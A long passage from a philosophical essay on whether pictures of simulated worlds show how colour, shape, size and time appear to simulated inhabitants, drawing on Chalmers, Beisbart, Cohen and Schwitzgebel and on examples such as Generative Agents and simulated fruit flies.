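Declos has proposed a refinement that ties virtual properties to a particular environment. This might help in cases where a data structure is in several virtual spaces at once, which Chalmers thinks can occasionally happen. Suppose two games share a file of plants, and the number stored for a certain petal stands for red in one game and blue in the other. We can sensibly say what colour the petal has in each game, but not what colour it has in virtual reality generally. The refinement doesn't settle Ludlow's case if the two clients serve the same game, because we would have to name the client as well.

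### Simulated galaxies

Most scientific simulations use no headset and have no standard way of drawing their objects. In *Virtual Realism*, Beisbart (2019) argues that Chalmers's account must still apply to them. His main example is a simulation of how matter in the universe clumps together. The program outputs lists of numbers giving the positions of "dark matter particles", and cosmologists turn some of these lists into plots or films. Beisbart thinks that if a virtual cat seen through a headset is a real object with virtual properties, so is a simulated galaxy.

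He considers the reply that a galaxy can't be virtually bluish if nobody looks at it. But on Chalmers's account, an object's colour depends only on the experiences it would cause if someone used suitable equipment. A scientist could save the numbers and draw them years later without changing the simulation. If simulated objects existed only while people watched them, that would be a kind of idealism, which is a strange view for a realist to accept. Prospect's *Where simulation ends and reality begins* lists independence from minds among the things Chalmers means by "real", and reports that a virtual dog would have it. A virtual colour is less independent than the dog because, although it would remain if everyone took off their headsets, it would not if everyone switched to headsets of a different design.

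Beisbart presents the extension as a problem for Chalmers, because it commits him to a great many objects. Programs sometimes estimate an area by scattering random points and counting how many land inside it. We could describe the points as pebbles that someone throws, though people usually don't. If there are virtual pebbles in such a program, any calculation can gain virtual objects once somebody tells a story about it. If there are none, the existence of virtual objects depends on how users think of a program, which Beisbart finds weird.

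The phrase "suitable equipment" is the more serious difficulty for colour. The palette is as arbitrary as in the Game of Life, so for every colour there is some equipment that would make the galaxy look that way. A commercial game comes with software that determines which colours count, but a cosmologist who prefers orange to blue for dense regions isn't making a mistake. By Chalmers's own reasoning about headsets, the simulated galaxy then has virtual colour only relative to a palette. Beisbart describes a similar case with simulated quarks, the particles that make up protons. They form patterns too small for their parts to differ in visible colour, but pictures of them use different colours anyway, and experienced viewers know that this is to make the pattern visible. The colours of a simulated forest in a research laboratory could easily serve the same purpose, even if the leaves happen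 to be green.

### A world with inhabitants and no users

Now suppose that conscious creatures live in the forest and nobody outside ever looks at it. Chalmers wrote his definition for people with headsets. The argument that follows extends it to these creatures and is not his.

Chalmers comes closest to it when he discusses permanent virtual reality, which the slides for *Spatial Illusions* define as lifelong embedding, in which all of a person's experiences have virtual causes. He says in the lectures that if we turned out to live in such a world, virtual perception would be normal for us, and the virtual roses that cause our reddish experiences would be red in the ordinary sense. The people in *The Matrix*, his usual example, have biological brains, but his reason is based on what is normal for the perceivers and doesn't seem to depend on what their brains are made of. If the creatures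 in the forest have greenish experiences when they look at leaves, the leaves are green for them, and they wouldn't need to call them "virtually" green.

Then people outside switch on a monitor. There are now two sets of normal conditions, and so two properties that a leaf might have:

- It is green for viewers if it causes greenish experiences in them when the normal software draws it.
- It is green for inhabitants if it causes greenish experiences in them under the conditions in which they normally see leaves.

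A leaf can have either property without the other. If everyone outside adopts software that draws leaves in orange, the leaf stops being green for viewers but keeps its colour for the inhabitants, because no value in the state has changed. The leaf's colour for the inhabitants might also change, if their simulated eyes change over many generations, while the picture on the monitor stays the same. Objects that differ in colour for viewers can even share a colour for inhabitants, as a leaf and a berry would for the creature with two receptors. Chalmers's treatment of two equally normal headsets suggests that neither the viewers nor the inhabitants have the better claim to the word "green".

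The second property is the one we want to know about, but we cannot use it as evidence of how the world appears to its inhabitants. To find out whether a leaf is green for them, we would first have to know whether they have experiences and whether those experiences resemble ours when we look at grass, which are the third and fourth steps of the inference. Arguing that the leaf must look green to the inhabitants because it is green for them would therefore assume the conclusion. We can check the first property by looking at the monitor, but it concerns viewers, not inhabitants.

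We could weaken the second property by removing the mention of greenish experiences, and say that two surfaces have the same colour for inhabitants if they are metamers for the inhabitants' simulated eyes under normal light. Someone with access to the simulation's state could test this without settling whether the inhabitants are conscious. But matches alone don't show how a surface looks to the inhabitants, just as they didn't for the standard observer.

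### What the theories of colour imply

Chalmers bases his definition on one theory of colour, and other theories give different results for the simulated leaf. Elsewhere in his lectures, he asks when a simulated thing of some kind is really a thing of that kind, and this question helps to sort the theories. He thinks a virtual library is a library but a virtual kitten is not a kitten. A simulation can reproduce anything that depends only on an abstract pattern of causes, or on such a pattern and the mental states involved, and he allows that the simulation itself might generate the minds. The question for colour is then whether being green is more like being a library or being a kitten.

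Having a colour is like being a library if colours are dispositions to cause experiences. This view belongs to a tradition that divides the qualities of objects into primary and secondary. Primary qualities, such as shape and size, are supposed to belong to objects regardless of how anyone perceives them. Secondary qualities, such as colour and taste, are powers to produce certain experiences in perceivers. People usually trace the distinction to John Locke, although Byrne and Hilbert, in *Are Colors Secondary Qualities?*, note that Locke himself arguably thought objects had no colours at all. They state the modern view as a formula with three terms left to fill in: to be green is to be disposed to cause experiences of kind $K$ in perceivers of kind $P$ under conditions of kind $C$.

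If $P$ stands for the inhabitants, a simulated leaf could be green in the full sense, since it could affect them in the right way. The green on the monitor is the colour we get when $P$ stands for viewers. The leaf is disposed to look green to viewers, much as a plant on an island without dogs can be poisonous to dogs. But it has this disposition because of how human eyes and the drawing software work, so the rendered green belongs to the viewers' world.

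Defenders of this theory disagree about how to specify $K$. Some say it is an experience in which the leaf looks green. Byrne and Hilbert think this is circular but harmless, as long as it isn't used to explain green to someone who has no idea what green is. Others try to describe the experience without colour words, but then it is disputable whether even a cucumber is disposed to cause it. Neither version lets us tell from outside whether an inhabitant's experience is of kind $K$.

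Byrne and Hilbert reject the theory, at least as something we could establish by reflecting on what it is like to see colours. In earlier work they defended reflectance physicalism, on which a surface's colour is a disposition to reflect light in a certain way. This makes being green like being a kitten. A simulated leaf reflects no light, so it isn't green, however its inhabitants see it. The light that reaches the viewer comes from the monitor, so if the theory covers light sources as well as surfaces, the rendered green belongs to the viewers' world again. (If it covers only surfaces, the picture on the monitor isn't green either.)

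Physicalism allows a counterpart of green in simulations that include light. In these, a leaf has a simulated reflectance that doesn't depend on viewers or inhabitants, and a rendering can be right or wrong about it. Byrne and Hilbert mention that a white patch looks green under a small green spotlight. A spotlight like that in the simulated forest could mislead viewers of the picture about how a pale leaf reflects light. But things we call green reflect light in many different ways, and physicalists usually group reflectances together when human vision treats them alike. So the simulation could determine the leaf's exact reflectance without determining that it belongs to a group called "green". Inhabitants with different eyes would have reason to group reflectances differently. If the program stores only a colour label, there is no simulated reflectance to group.

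Cohen (2020), in *Color*, defends colour functionalism, according to which red is the property that disposes things to look red, whatever that property turns out to be. He compares this to being a can-opener, since anything that opens cans is one, whether it's made of steel or gold. Different structures could play the role of red in worlds with different physics, so the theory seems to allow a stored number to play it in a simulated world. Cohen didn't have simulations in mind, but his theory fits the two-property case better than the others do, because it already has to deal with perceivers who disagree. People with typical colour vision differ in which light they see as pure green, with no blue or yellow in it, choosing wavelengths from about 490 to 520 nanometres. Cohen sees no principled way to decide who is right, so he makes colours relative to perceivers and settings. The same lump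 of coal can then be grey for Jack in one setting and black for Jill in another.

On Cohen's view, the simulated leaf would be green for viewers at a monitor and perhaps some other colour for inhabitants in their forest. The rendered green belongs to the leaf, and so to the simulated world, but only relative to perceivers outside that world. Cohen adds that "red", when we use it without qualification, refers to what looks red to visual systems like ours in circumstances that we typically encounter. This is a convention of our speech, so if the inhabitants have a colour word for leaves, it would presumably refer to how leaves look to visual systems like theirs, and we would be guessing if we translated it as "green".

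Finally, some philosophers hold that nothing has the colours we see. They say our experience presents green as a simple quality spread over the surface of a leaf, and physicists find no such quality there. By the rough test in Chalmers's *Perception and the Fall from Eden*, an experience of a red square is correct when there is a red square in front of the person. If nothing is ever red, no experience of a red square is correct. On this view, the simulated leaf isn't green, and neither is the monitor or a leaf in a real forest.

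This result affects what pictures can reveal about inhabitants less than one might expect. An inhabitant that received the same image as the viewer could still have a similar experience, whether or not the leaf is green in any sense. It would have to respond to the image much as the viewer does, and the leaf's being green would not substitute for that on any of the theories.

### The fictionalist alternative

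According to Chalmers, most philosophers who have written about virtual worlds are fictionalists. They think a virtual dragon, like Gandalf, exists only in a story. Chalmers objects that they rely too much on games. When he talks to a friend in Second Life, an online world with no set goal, the conversation really happens. He sees no reason to call the virtual bodies fictional, since they are data structures that really interact.

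Beisbart's criticism leads him towards fictionalism, and he describes a version based on Kendall Walton's theory of make-believe. If children playing in a wood agree that tree stumps count as bears, then thirty stumps make thirty bears in the game. Walton calls the stumps props. They make things true in the game, and nobody has to believe that the bears exist. In a virtual world, the props could be the images on the screen or processes in the computer. Fictionalists and Chalmers already agree that these exist, so fictionalists need to posit fewer objects than he does.

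Whether a rendering can be wrong about the leaf depends on which props we choose. If the images are the props, the leaf is green in the game because the picture is green, so the picture can't show the wrong colour. If the processes in the computer are the props, the players might agree that a certain stored number counts as green, and a faulty screen could then show the wrong colour. But the players are still outside the simulation, and they could have chosen another colour for the same number.

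Fictionalists have had little reason to ask how an inhabitant with experiences would change their account, because neither Walton's stumps nor the dragons in most games see anything. If a creature in the forest has experiences, it has them whether or not anyone outside is playing, and the players can't decide by agreement what those experiences are like. A fictionalist could still say that the forest is fictional and the creature is real, but the players' decision to count the leaves as green wouldn't affect how the leaves look to the creature.

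## Whether shape, size and time are safer than colour

Shape is a safer guide than colour to how a simulated world appears to its inhabitants, but part of what looks like shape on a monitor is as arbitrary as a palette. Someone who accepts that the green on the monitor comes from human eyes and drawing software may still trust the outlines, because shape and size are traditionally considered primary qualities. On that view, the picture at least shows that the leaf is oval and that the creature crosses the clearing in ten seconds, and the creature would presumably find the same.

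### A room drawn twice as wide

A simulated world could be a grid of cells, each with an address $(x, y)$. A creature lives in a room that measures six cells from west to east and six from south to north. It has a rod three cells long, which it can turn. One program draws each cell 10 pixels wide and 10 high. Another draws each cell 20 wide and 10 high, which doubles every horizontal distance.

| | In the state | Plain drawing | Stretched drawing |
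|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the rod, lying west to east | 3 cells | 30 pixels | 60 pixels |
| Length of the rod, lying south to north | 3 cells | 30 pixels | 30 pixels |
| Room | 6 × 6 cells | 60 × 60 pixels | 120 × 60 pixels |
| Ball rolling east, per step | 1 cell | 10 pixels | 20 pixels |
| Ball rolling north, per step | 1 cell | 10 pixels | 10 pixels |

The creature lays the rod along the south wall and finds that it fits twice. The rod also fits twice along the west wall, and a ball takes six steps to cross the room in either direction. These results don't depend on which program draws the room, because the update rule doesn't use the pictures. A better instrument would also be made of cells, so its results wouldn't depend on the drawing program either.

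A viewer of the stretched drawing sees the rod shrink by half as it turns. Either the drawing is stretched, or rods in this world really change length when they turn, and the picture alone can't show which. In a simulation it isn't even clear that these are two possibilities. Let $T$ double every $x$ in the state, and let the programmer rewrite the update rule to match:

$$F' = T\,F\,T^{-1}$$

If the new simulation starts from $T(s_0)$, its state at every later step $t$ is $T(s_t)$. When the ball rolls east, it now moves two addresses per step, and an ordinary drawing of this world is identical to the stretched drawing of the old one. The creature still finds that its rod fits twice along each wall. The programmer has changed the world's numbers, but it is hard to say what else has changed.

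Despite the stretch, the viewer can still see which cells touch, what order things come in along a wall, and how many there are. Ratios between two horizontal lengths are also correct. But the stretch changes the ratio of horizontal to vertical lengths, so a 45-degree diagonal appears at about 27 degrees and circles appear as ovals. The viewer can recover the creature's own ratios by counting how many times the rod fits along each wall instead of measuring in pixels.

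Even the plain drawing may mislead. If the creature can step diagonally in the same time as it steps straight, the farthest cells it can reach in three steps form a square around it. If it also measures distance by walking time, every cell on that square is equally far from the centre, so the square meets our definition of a circle.

### A step a second or a step a day

The creature crosses its room in six steps, which take six seconds if the computer calculates one step a second and six days if it calculates one a day. The creature's clock adds one to a counter at each step, so it goes from 100 to 106 either way, and the creature remembers a walk of six ticks. Nothing in the state records how long the computer took, so the creature would not notice if someone switched the machine off for a year between ticks 103 and 104.

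Schwitzgebel (2017), in *Kant Meets Cyberpunk*, makes the same point with Kate and Peer, two simulated people from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*. They lie in a meadow and watch clouds for what seems to them about ten minutes. A computer of the next century might run the scene in a split second, and one from the early 21st century might need days or years. ENIAC, a computer of the 1940s, would need many generations of maintenance crews to finish it.

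A viewer can't judge from the film whether a creature is quick or sluggish by its own standards, because whoever plays the film chooses the speed. The viewer can count ticks and usually work out the order of events, even if the film runs backwards. For example, the creature's memory at tick 106 contains a record of the ball it passed at tick 103, but its memory at 103 contains nothing about 106, so a viewer can tell that 103 came first.

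This assumes that nobody outside affects the simulation. If a person at a keyboard answers the creature's questions within a minute, the answer takes up to 60 ticks to arrive at one tick a second, but usually arrives by the next tick at one tick a day. The creature could learn something about the computer's speed from the delay. Some people also think that a slow enough computer couldn't host consciousness. Schwitzgebel calls this view coherent, though he finds such views more common among people who doubt that AI could be conscious at all. If they are right, slowing the computer could end the creature's experience without changing any frame of the film.

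In Egan's novel, a simulated copy of a man counts aloud while the computer calculates the moments of his count at different speeds and then out of order, and he notices nothing. The scene illustrates the puzzle, but because it is fiction it can't tell us what such a man would notice. The change of order is harder to accept than the change of speed, because a program with an ordinary update rule needs $s_4$ to calculate $s_5$. It can skip ahead only in simple cases, such as a ball rolling freely at constant speed. Otherwise the computer has to run the steps in order at least once, and running them out of order afterwards may only replay them. Schwitzgebel treats time as real in his own argument for a similar reason: computation seems to involve changes from one state to the next, and change seems to require time.

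### What makes a stored number a distance

A programmer could draw each cell of the grid at a random but fixed place on the monitor. As the creature walked along a wall, its dot would jump around the screen. This picture contains as much information as the ordinary one, but it seems wrong about where things are. That can't be because it doesn't match the layout of the computer's memory, since the ordinary picture may not match it either. Programs often store a grid as a single list, row after row, so in a grid 100 cells wide, a cell's eastern neighbour is the next entry and its northern neighbour is 100 entries away.

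The shuffled picture misrepresents what affects what. A ball stops when there is a wall in the next cell, regardless of what is in a cell fifty columns away. Chalmers's account of space relies on facts of this kind. His *Finding Space in a Nonspatial World* defends "spatial functionalism", the view that space is whatever plays the space role. He compares this to colour. Physicists couldn't find redness as a simple quality, so many philosophers gave up that idea and took redness to be whatever property causes our experiences of red. Chalmers thinks physics calls for the same move with space, because relativity makes shape relative to a frame of reference and some theories of quantum gravity leave space out of the basic description of the world. On this view, we can still say that tables are square if we mean that they have whatever property plays the role of squareness.

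In *The Simulation Hypothesis*, Chalmers divides the role into parts for motion, interaction and perception. Roughly, a thing's location changes continuously as it moves, things interact more when they are closer, and a thing at a certain distance tends to cause an experience of something at that distance. The slides for *Spatial Illusions* sum up the part about interaction with the slogan "Distance is what there's no action at".

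The grid addresses fit the criteria of motion and interaction well, except that things move in small jumps, while positions in the computer's memory fit them badly. On this account, the room therefore has a layout that a drawing can show correctly or incorrectly, even if nobody ever looks at the room. The room also stays square when the programmer doubles every $x$, because rods and balls behave as before. Shape's main advantage over colour is that, in many simulations, the update rule uses positions at every step, but a colour label does nothing until the drawing program reads it.

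The part about perception is more contentious. Chalmers's definition of virtual colour can obviously be extended to shape, so that a room is virtually square if it causes squarish experiences in people with normal equipment. Alyssa Ney's *On Phenomenal Functionalism about the Properties of Virtual and Non-virtual Objects* criticises the general principle that an object's properties depend on the experiences it typically causes in normal perceivers. The principle is much less plausible for shape than for colour, because a shape doesn't seem to consist in effects on perceivers. Whether a table fits through a door doesn't depend on anyone being in the house. On the extended definition, if everyone outside adopted the stretched drawing, the creature's room would become virtually oblong, although the rod would still fit twice along every wall. Declos, in *Virtual properties*, thinks defenders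 of Chalmers's view can answer the objection that it doesn't extend to all types of property.

Chalmers replied to Ney by clarifying and defending his spatial functionalism, which allows the answer that the space role need not mention experience. He notes that some versions of spatial functionalism rely on the role of space in physical laws, and others on its connection to experience. If we use only physical laws, or the update rule in a simulation, the room's shape depends on rods, balls and walls, and the objection no longer applies. Chalmers's own version includes perception, but he says he would like to see one developed that leaves experience out entirely.

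The philosopher Christopher Peacocke raises an awkward case for Chalmers. In a world with two dimensions of space, sounds affect each other only if they are close in pitch, and they can move gradually from one pitch to another. Pitch then has the same role in motion and interaction as a dimension of space, yet it seems absurd to call it a third dimension. Chalmers answers that if we discovered that pitch also caused our experiences of, say, height, we would conclude that height in our world partly consists of pitch. If pitch had only the roles in motion and interaction, he finds the case less clear.

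Programmers face this problem when they choose how to render a simulation. Suppose every object in a grid has a third number besides its two coordinates, and objects collide only if their third numbers are close. One programmer draws this number as height, so viewers see a solid world where things pass over and under each other. Another plays it as a tone, so viewers see a flat world and hear the third number. Both renderings are faithful to the simulation's state. Chalmers's account might favour height, but the creatures might still experience the number as something more like a tone or warmth.

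The philosopher Terence Horgan rejects this approach. He thinks we are directly acquainted with spatial properties and that nothing in a simulation has them, so a lifelong inhabitant would be wrong about nearly everything around it. If he is right, the simulated leaf is no more oval than it is green, and the only oval is on the monitor. Chalmers replies that the space we seem to be acquainted with is absolute and Euclidean, and that physics gives us no reason to think our own world contains it. It is still true that Michael Jordan is over six feet tall, so ordinary claims about size can be true without that kind of space. Horgan's position is hard to refute, but it affects the inference from picture to experience less than he might expect, because a creature could have squarish experiences in a world without squares.

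### Stretched worlds

The creature can find with its rod that the walls are equal, but they might still look unequal to it, as the Müller-Lyer lines do to someone who has measured them. To connect measurements with experience, we need an account of what experiences of shape depend on. Philosophers have worked on this with thought experiments about whole worlds that differ from ours in size or proportion.

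In Brad Thompson's thought experiment, Doubled Earth is just like Earth except that everything on it is twice as big. Chalmers, in *Three Puzzles About Spatial Experience*, finds it overwhelmingly plausible that neither its people nor ours are under an illusion about size. Their experience of what they call a metre rule is plausibly the same as our experience of ours, though their rule is two of our metres long. If so, experience presents only relative sizes, and watching the forest on a cinema screen instead of a phone gives a viewer no reason to think the trees look bigger to the inhabitants.

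Susan Hurley introduced the counterpart for shape, El Greco World, which Thompson (2010) discusses in *The spatial content of experience*. Everything in it is twice as long in one fixed direction, and the laws of motion differ to match. Its people would call a shape square that we would call a 2:1 rectangle. As the shape turns, its sides gradually change length, as they would in a stretched video, and after a quarter turn the long sides have become the short ones. The rewritten grid world, with its doubled $x$, crudely simulates such a place.

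Max, on Earth, sees a square. His counterpart Twin Max, whose stretched brain works in the same way, sees a 2:1 rectangle and calls it square. Many people feel that Twin Max is under an illusion. Thompson argues that he isn't, and Chalmers agrees, using a case that doesn't require strange laws. According to special relativity, an object moving past us at 0.87 times the speed of light shrinks in its direction of travel by a factor of

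$$\sqrt{1 - 0.87^2} \approx 0.49.$$

A copy of Earth moving at that speed would be squashed to about half its length as measured by us, and we would be equally squashed as measured by its people. Since neither side has a better claim to be at rest, it would be odd to say that only one of them sees shapes correctly.

One could avoid the question of illusion by saying that Twin Max has a different experience, that of a rectangle. Chalmers objects that this would fit badly with Twin Max's behaviour, because Twin Max treats all four sides alike in everything he judges and builds. Nothing he does would reflect the shape's looking oblong to him.

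Thompson's and Chalmers's conclusion applies to the viewer of the stretched room, though neither was writing about pictures of simulations. The viewer experiences an oblong, but the inhabitants, if they are conscious and work as we do, experience a square, because they are in Twin Max's position. The rod is therefore a better guide than the outline to how the room appears to them. Even if experience depended on the real proportions of one's surroundings, the outline would still be unreliable, because nothing in the simulation makes the plain proportions more real than the stretched ones.

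Twin Max has squarish experiences because Max does and the two work alike. A simulated creature that doesn't work like any human has no such counterpart, so we can't conclude from its measurements that anything looks square to it. For that creature, the argument shows only that stretching the drawing makes no difference.

Chalmers also considers a world that is the mirror image of ours. He tentatively thinks there is no deep difference between experiencing something on the left and experiencing it on the right, apart from associations such as which hand one writes with. If so, a creature in a reversed world, with all its habits reversed too, might have exactly the same experience as its original. A viewer who saw the forest in a mirror would get every left and right wrong, but might still be right about what it is like to be there. This reasoning doesn't extend to a stretched world, because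 experiences of a square and of an oblong do seem to differ in themselves.

### A computer that is nowhere

In all these cases, something is assumed to be spread out in space, even if only the computer. Schwitzgebel asks whether anything has to be. He argues that a view associated with Immanuel Kant might be true, though he doesn't claim it is likely. On this view, things as they are in themselves have no spatial properties, and space is the way our minds present them.

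Schwitzgebel's example starts from the Turing machine, a simple device that can in principle carry out any computation. It has a tape with symbols on it and a head that reads one symbol at a time. Depending on the symbol and the machine's current state, the head writes a new symbol, the machine enters a new state, and the head moves one place along the tape. Schwitzgebel replaces the machine with Angel, an immaterial soul with a perfect memory that exists in time but not in space. Angel's moods serve as the machine's states, and the musical notes it imagines serve as symbols. Whole numbers take the place of the tape, and Angel associates one note with each number. If Angel is 23 per cent happy and recalls the note E for the number 2, a rule might tell it to associate G with 2 from now on, become 52 per cent happy and move on to the number 3.

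If Angel can carry out any computation, and if computation is enough for minds, Angel could run Kate, Peer and their meadow, even though nothing in Angel is arranged in space. Suppose Angel could somehow dictate the simulation's state to a person with a monitor (an addition to Schwitzgebel's story). That person could draw the meadow as well as anyone could from an ordinary computer. The drawing would be spread out in space because monitors are, so it would be no evidence that whatever ran the simulation was too.

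Schwitzgebel considers a reply from spatial functionalists. To produce a stable world in which stones land where people throw them, Angel must somehow keep track of what is next to what, and perhaps that is all it takes to have spatial properties. Schwitzgebel answers that if space is by definition something that produces spatial experiences in us, it still depends on minds, as his Kantian says. If the definition leaves out our experiences, he would have to change Angel so that it no longer runs a large, stable world, and he admits that this comes close to general scepticism about the world. His argument is therefore weaker against a functionalism based only on motion and interaction. On that account, the meadow has a layout even inside Angel, and a drawing can show it correctly.

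Schwitzgebel allows, as part of the Kantian picture, that minds built differently from ours, but no less intelligent, might not experience things as laid out in space at all. This is the more troubling part of the picture for the viewer, because the creature in the grid could know its room as a list of which cells lead to which and how many steps each route takes. It could lay its rod along both walls, count correctly and never bump into anything, without the room looking square to it.

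## What simulated creatures receive through their senses

Many simulated characters already receive something like a list of routes through a room, though an animal that knew its room only in this way would be unusual. The people who build these characters supply whatever data makes them behave as intended, and providing a picture often isn't worth the effort. Most of the characters aren't inhabitants in the strict sense, but we can still compare their data with the picture on the monitor without assuming that any of them is conscious.

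### A cartoon town in sentences

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) describes a small town called Smallville with 25 characters. Viewers see a map from above, in the style of a simple video game. Each character appears as a cartoon figure, with emojis in a speech bubble over its head to show what it is doing. A language model (a version of ChatGPT) chooses the characters' actions, but it receives only text, without the map or the emojis.

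The program stores the town's layout as a tree in which houses contain rooms and rooms contain objects. If "stove" comes under "kitchen" in the tree, the model receives the sentence "there is a stove in the kitchen". At each step, the program also adds everything within a preset visual range to a character's memory. A typical entry is "The refrigerator is empty", which doesn't include the refrigerator's colour, though the refrigerator has to be drawn in some colour in the cartoon.

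A person outside the simulation can type that the stove in Isabella's apartment is burning, and Isabella turns it off and remakes her breakfast. (Park and colleagues explain that such verbs are shorthand and don't imply human-like agency.) She responds because the stove's status changed from "turned on" to "burning", and she would do the same whether or not the map showed smoke, though someone watching the map would suppose that she saw some.

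The characters' information can also be out of date. Each character keeps its own copy of the parts of the tree it has visited, and updates its copy of a room only when it returns there. The model receives only some of a character's memories at a time. The program scores them for recency, importance and relevance to the situation, and passes on the highest-scoring ones that fit. The recency score of an unused memory falls by about 11 per cent per day of game time.

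*Infected Smallville* (2025), a study of how the threat of disease affects the characters' social lives, uses an adapted version of the same town, again with 25 characters. The input is still text, but it is longer than in 2023 because newer language models can read much more at once. When the researchers interviewed a character, they could attach up to 1,000 memory entries to a question.

The cartoon correctly shows who is in the kitchen and who has just walked in, and this matches the text the model receives. The characters therefore receive the locations of things, at least nearby ones, but not their colours.

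### Characters that read the game's values

Characters in video games often receive less than a sentence. Brian Tomasik, who writes about the ethics of suffering, collects examples from published source code. In Tomasik's *Do Video-Game Characters Matter Morally?*, one of these comes from the game *Revenge of the Titans*, where drones choose a building to attack by giving each building a rating:

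$$\text{rating} = \text{cost} \times \frac{\text{damage}}{\text{maximum hit points}} \times \text{factor} \times \text{distance modifier}$$

Hit points measure how much damage something can take. The player sees buildings that may differ in shape and colour, but the formula contains only five numbers for each building. All else being equal, a building with a cost of 200 and a damage value of 10 gets the same rating as one with a cost of 100 and a damage value of 20. The drone then has no basis in the formula for preferring either, so the two are rather like metamers for it, however different they look to the player.

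Another of Tomasik's examples is a planning problem for a game character. The character's world consists of a town, a field and a castle, plus the facts that the town borders the field and the field borders the castle. These facts are enough to work out that the route from the town to the castle goes through the field. An artist could draw a river and a sunset behind the castle, but neither would be part of the problem the character has to solve.

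Programs that learn to play complicated games can receive far longer lists. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at *Dota 2* in 2019, worked from thousands of values supplied by the game instead of the picture on the screen. A person watching a match saw a forest with heroes and monsters in it, while the program received positions, health values and similar data for those heroes and monsters.

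### Screams that only the player hears

Suppose a sword strikes a character in a game. The game lowers the character's hit points from 10 to 7, plays a two-second recording of a scream, and sends nearby characters a message containing an "ally hurt" flag and a position. One of them comes running. This companion is responding to the message, though the player will naturally think it heard the scream. The recording, a list of 88,200 samples, went only to the loudspeaker. The companion would have come just as quickly if the player had muted the sound or a programmer had replaced the scream with laughter.

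An injured game character doesn't receive the sound of its own scream. Tomasik points out that specific wiring makes people squint and scream when they are in pain, whereas a programmer can make a game character do both with nothing going on "under the hood". He compares this to acting, which also breaks the usual link between behaviour and what happens inside.

Tomasik thinks that even present-day game characters matter morally to a tiny degree, a view that depends on a very undemanding account of sentience. An actor who seems to have a sword in his chest really has it under his armpit, but a game character really loses hit points and recoils. Tomasik's reasons concern how a character's program responds to injury, so they would presumably apply almost as well with the sound off. Damage can also be invisible to the player. If a monster dies only after three blows, the program has to count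 them, but the count may never appear on the screen.

Tomasik also imagines two films that are identical in every pixel. One shows a person dying painfully, and the other shows an actor who enjoyed pretending to die. He uses the films to question whether images have any moral importance by themselves. They are also a reason not to infer a simulated character's experience from its picture. Two games could show the same scream even if one stores only the character's hit points and the other simulates its brain in detail.

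He suggests that the display might matter because the pixels could unify a character whose operations would otherwise be scattered around the computer. On this view, which he offers as only one possibility, we can think of the pixels as the character's body. Even then, the character wouldn't see its own body, because its program doesn't read the pixels.

### Flies with cameras for eyes

Some simulated animals do receive images. *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion* (Vaxenburg, Siwanowicz and colleagues, 2025) describes flybody, a simulated fruit fly built from microscope images of real flies. Each eye is a simulated camera with a 150-degree field of view and a resolution of 32 × 32 pixels. Each pixel therefore covers about 4.7 degrees, which is close to the spacing of the facets in a real fruit fly's eye and about half the width of a fist at arm's length. Together, the two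 eyes deliver 6,144 numbers, three for each pixel.

The researchers show some of these blurry grey frames next to a sharp picture that the program rendered from the same position "for visualization only". The sharp picture contains detail that never reaches the fly's controller, so a view from the position of a creature's eyes is not enough to show what the creature receives.

The neural network that flies the model has two parts. The upper part receives a compressed version of the images, 62 numbers about the body's posture and movement, and two numbers that specify the target height and speed. No real fly has a sense organ for those last two, and a viewer can't see them. The lower part moves the wings. It receives the same 62 numbers and a steering command from the upper part, but no visual input. A separate network for walking receives 286 numbers, mostly about the body, and no images.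 A film of the walking fly could show a floor and a horizon, but the network receives no visual information about either.

NeuroMechFly, a similar project, simulates a fly with 65 body segments and 122 degrees of freedom, and its developers added vision and smell in 2024, according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025). *Simulating embodied sensorimotor control with NeuroMechFly v2*, the model's documentation, describes eyes whose facets form a hexagonal lattice, and smell receptors on the antennae and the maxillary palps (a pair of small appendages near the mouth).

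*Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (Kutscher, Keller and colleagues, 2026) uses this body for agents that explore without external reward. The eyes have two types of facet, pale and yellow, and the program computes their responses from pixels. Real fruit flies can see ultraviolet, but an ordinary renderer's pixels contain none, so the simulated fly, like a starling in front of a monitor, receives no ultraviolet. The fly also receives a smell signal from each side of its body. A viewer can't see the odour unless the programmer draws a marker for it.

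Software condenses the fly's vision, smell and body data into 310 numbers. Every 100 milliseconds, the agent chooses one of seven actions, such as walking forward, turning hard left or grooming. The physics program then simulates the body for 1,000 time steps before the next choice. An ordinary film would show about three frames in this time, and a viewer might see a reaction in leg movements that only carry out the previous choice.

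### A fly's wiring without a picture

In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) put a much more detailed brain in the NeuroMechFly body. They turned the connectome of one female fruit fly, a map of its neurons and the connections between them, into a network of 172,433 simulated neurons. They used settings from an earlier brain model and did not train the network. If we count the network and the body as one simulation, this fly comes closer than the others to being an inhabitant, because its brain is then part of the simulation's state.

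The simulated fly's senses are modelled more crudely than its brain. It receives no image. When an object looms ahead, a fixed rule directly raises the firing rates of certain neurons that, in a real fly, respond only after earlier cells have processed signals from the eye. The same rule makes smell receptors fire when there is an odour, but keeps their total firing rate fixed, so the network does not have to process the strength of the smell.

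The fly walked around walls and reached 95 per cent of 32 odour sources, compared with 18 per cent for a network with shuffled connections. When the researchers set the looming signal to zero in a smaller arena, the fly touched the wall for 233 steps, while the intact fly never touched it. A viewer of the film would be right to conclude that the walls affected the fly's senses, but wrong to conclude that the fly received a view of them.

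A rule written by the researchers compares the odour on the fly's left and right and calculates the turn, though a viewer might also assume that the fly's brain does this. The simulated brain supplies a single number, the "valence", which determines how strongly the fly turns towards the odour or away from it. Without the mushroom body, a part of the brain involved in learning about smells, the fly reached none of the three odour sources in the smaller arena. When the researchers fixed the valence at 1.44, close to the intact fly's 1.41, the fly reached all three in every run, still without the mushroom body.

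The learning experiments could also mislead a viewer. After the researchers exposed the fly to an odour while a punishment signal weakened some of its connections, none of 20 flies reached the source of the odour. The same happened after the punishment alone, so the result did not show that the flies had learned to avoid that smell, as a viewer might have concluded. In this version of the network, about two-thirds of the cells that normally encode smells fired whether or not there was an odour, and two different odours produced nearly the same pattern. After the researchers weakened one class of connections to 15 per cent of their original strength, only the flies that had met the punishment and the odour together stayed away.

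In both versions of the network, an odour changed the activity of the smell receptors, but in the first version most of that change disappeared deeper in the network. The second step of the inference therefore needs more care, because a feature can reach a creature's sense organs without reaching whatever part of the creature matters for experience.

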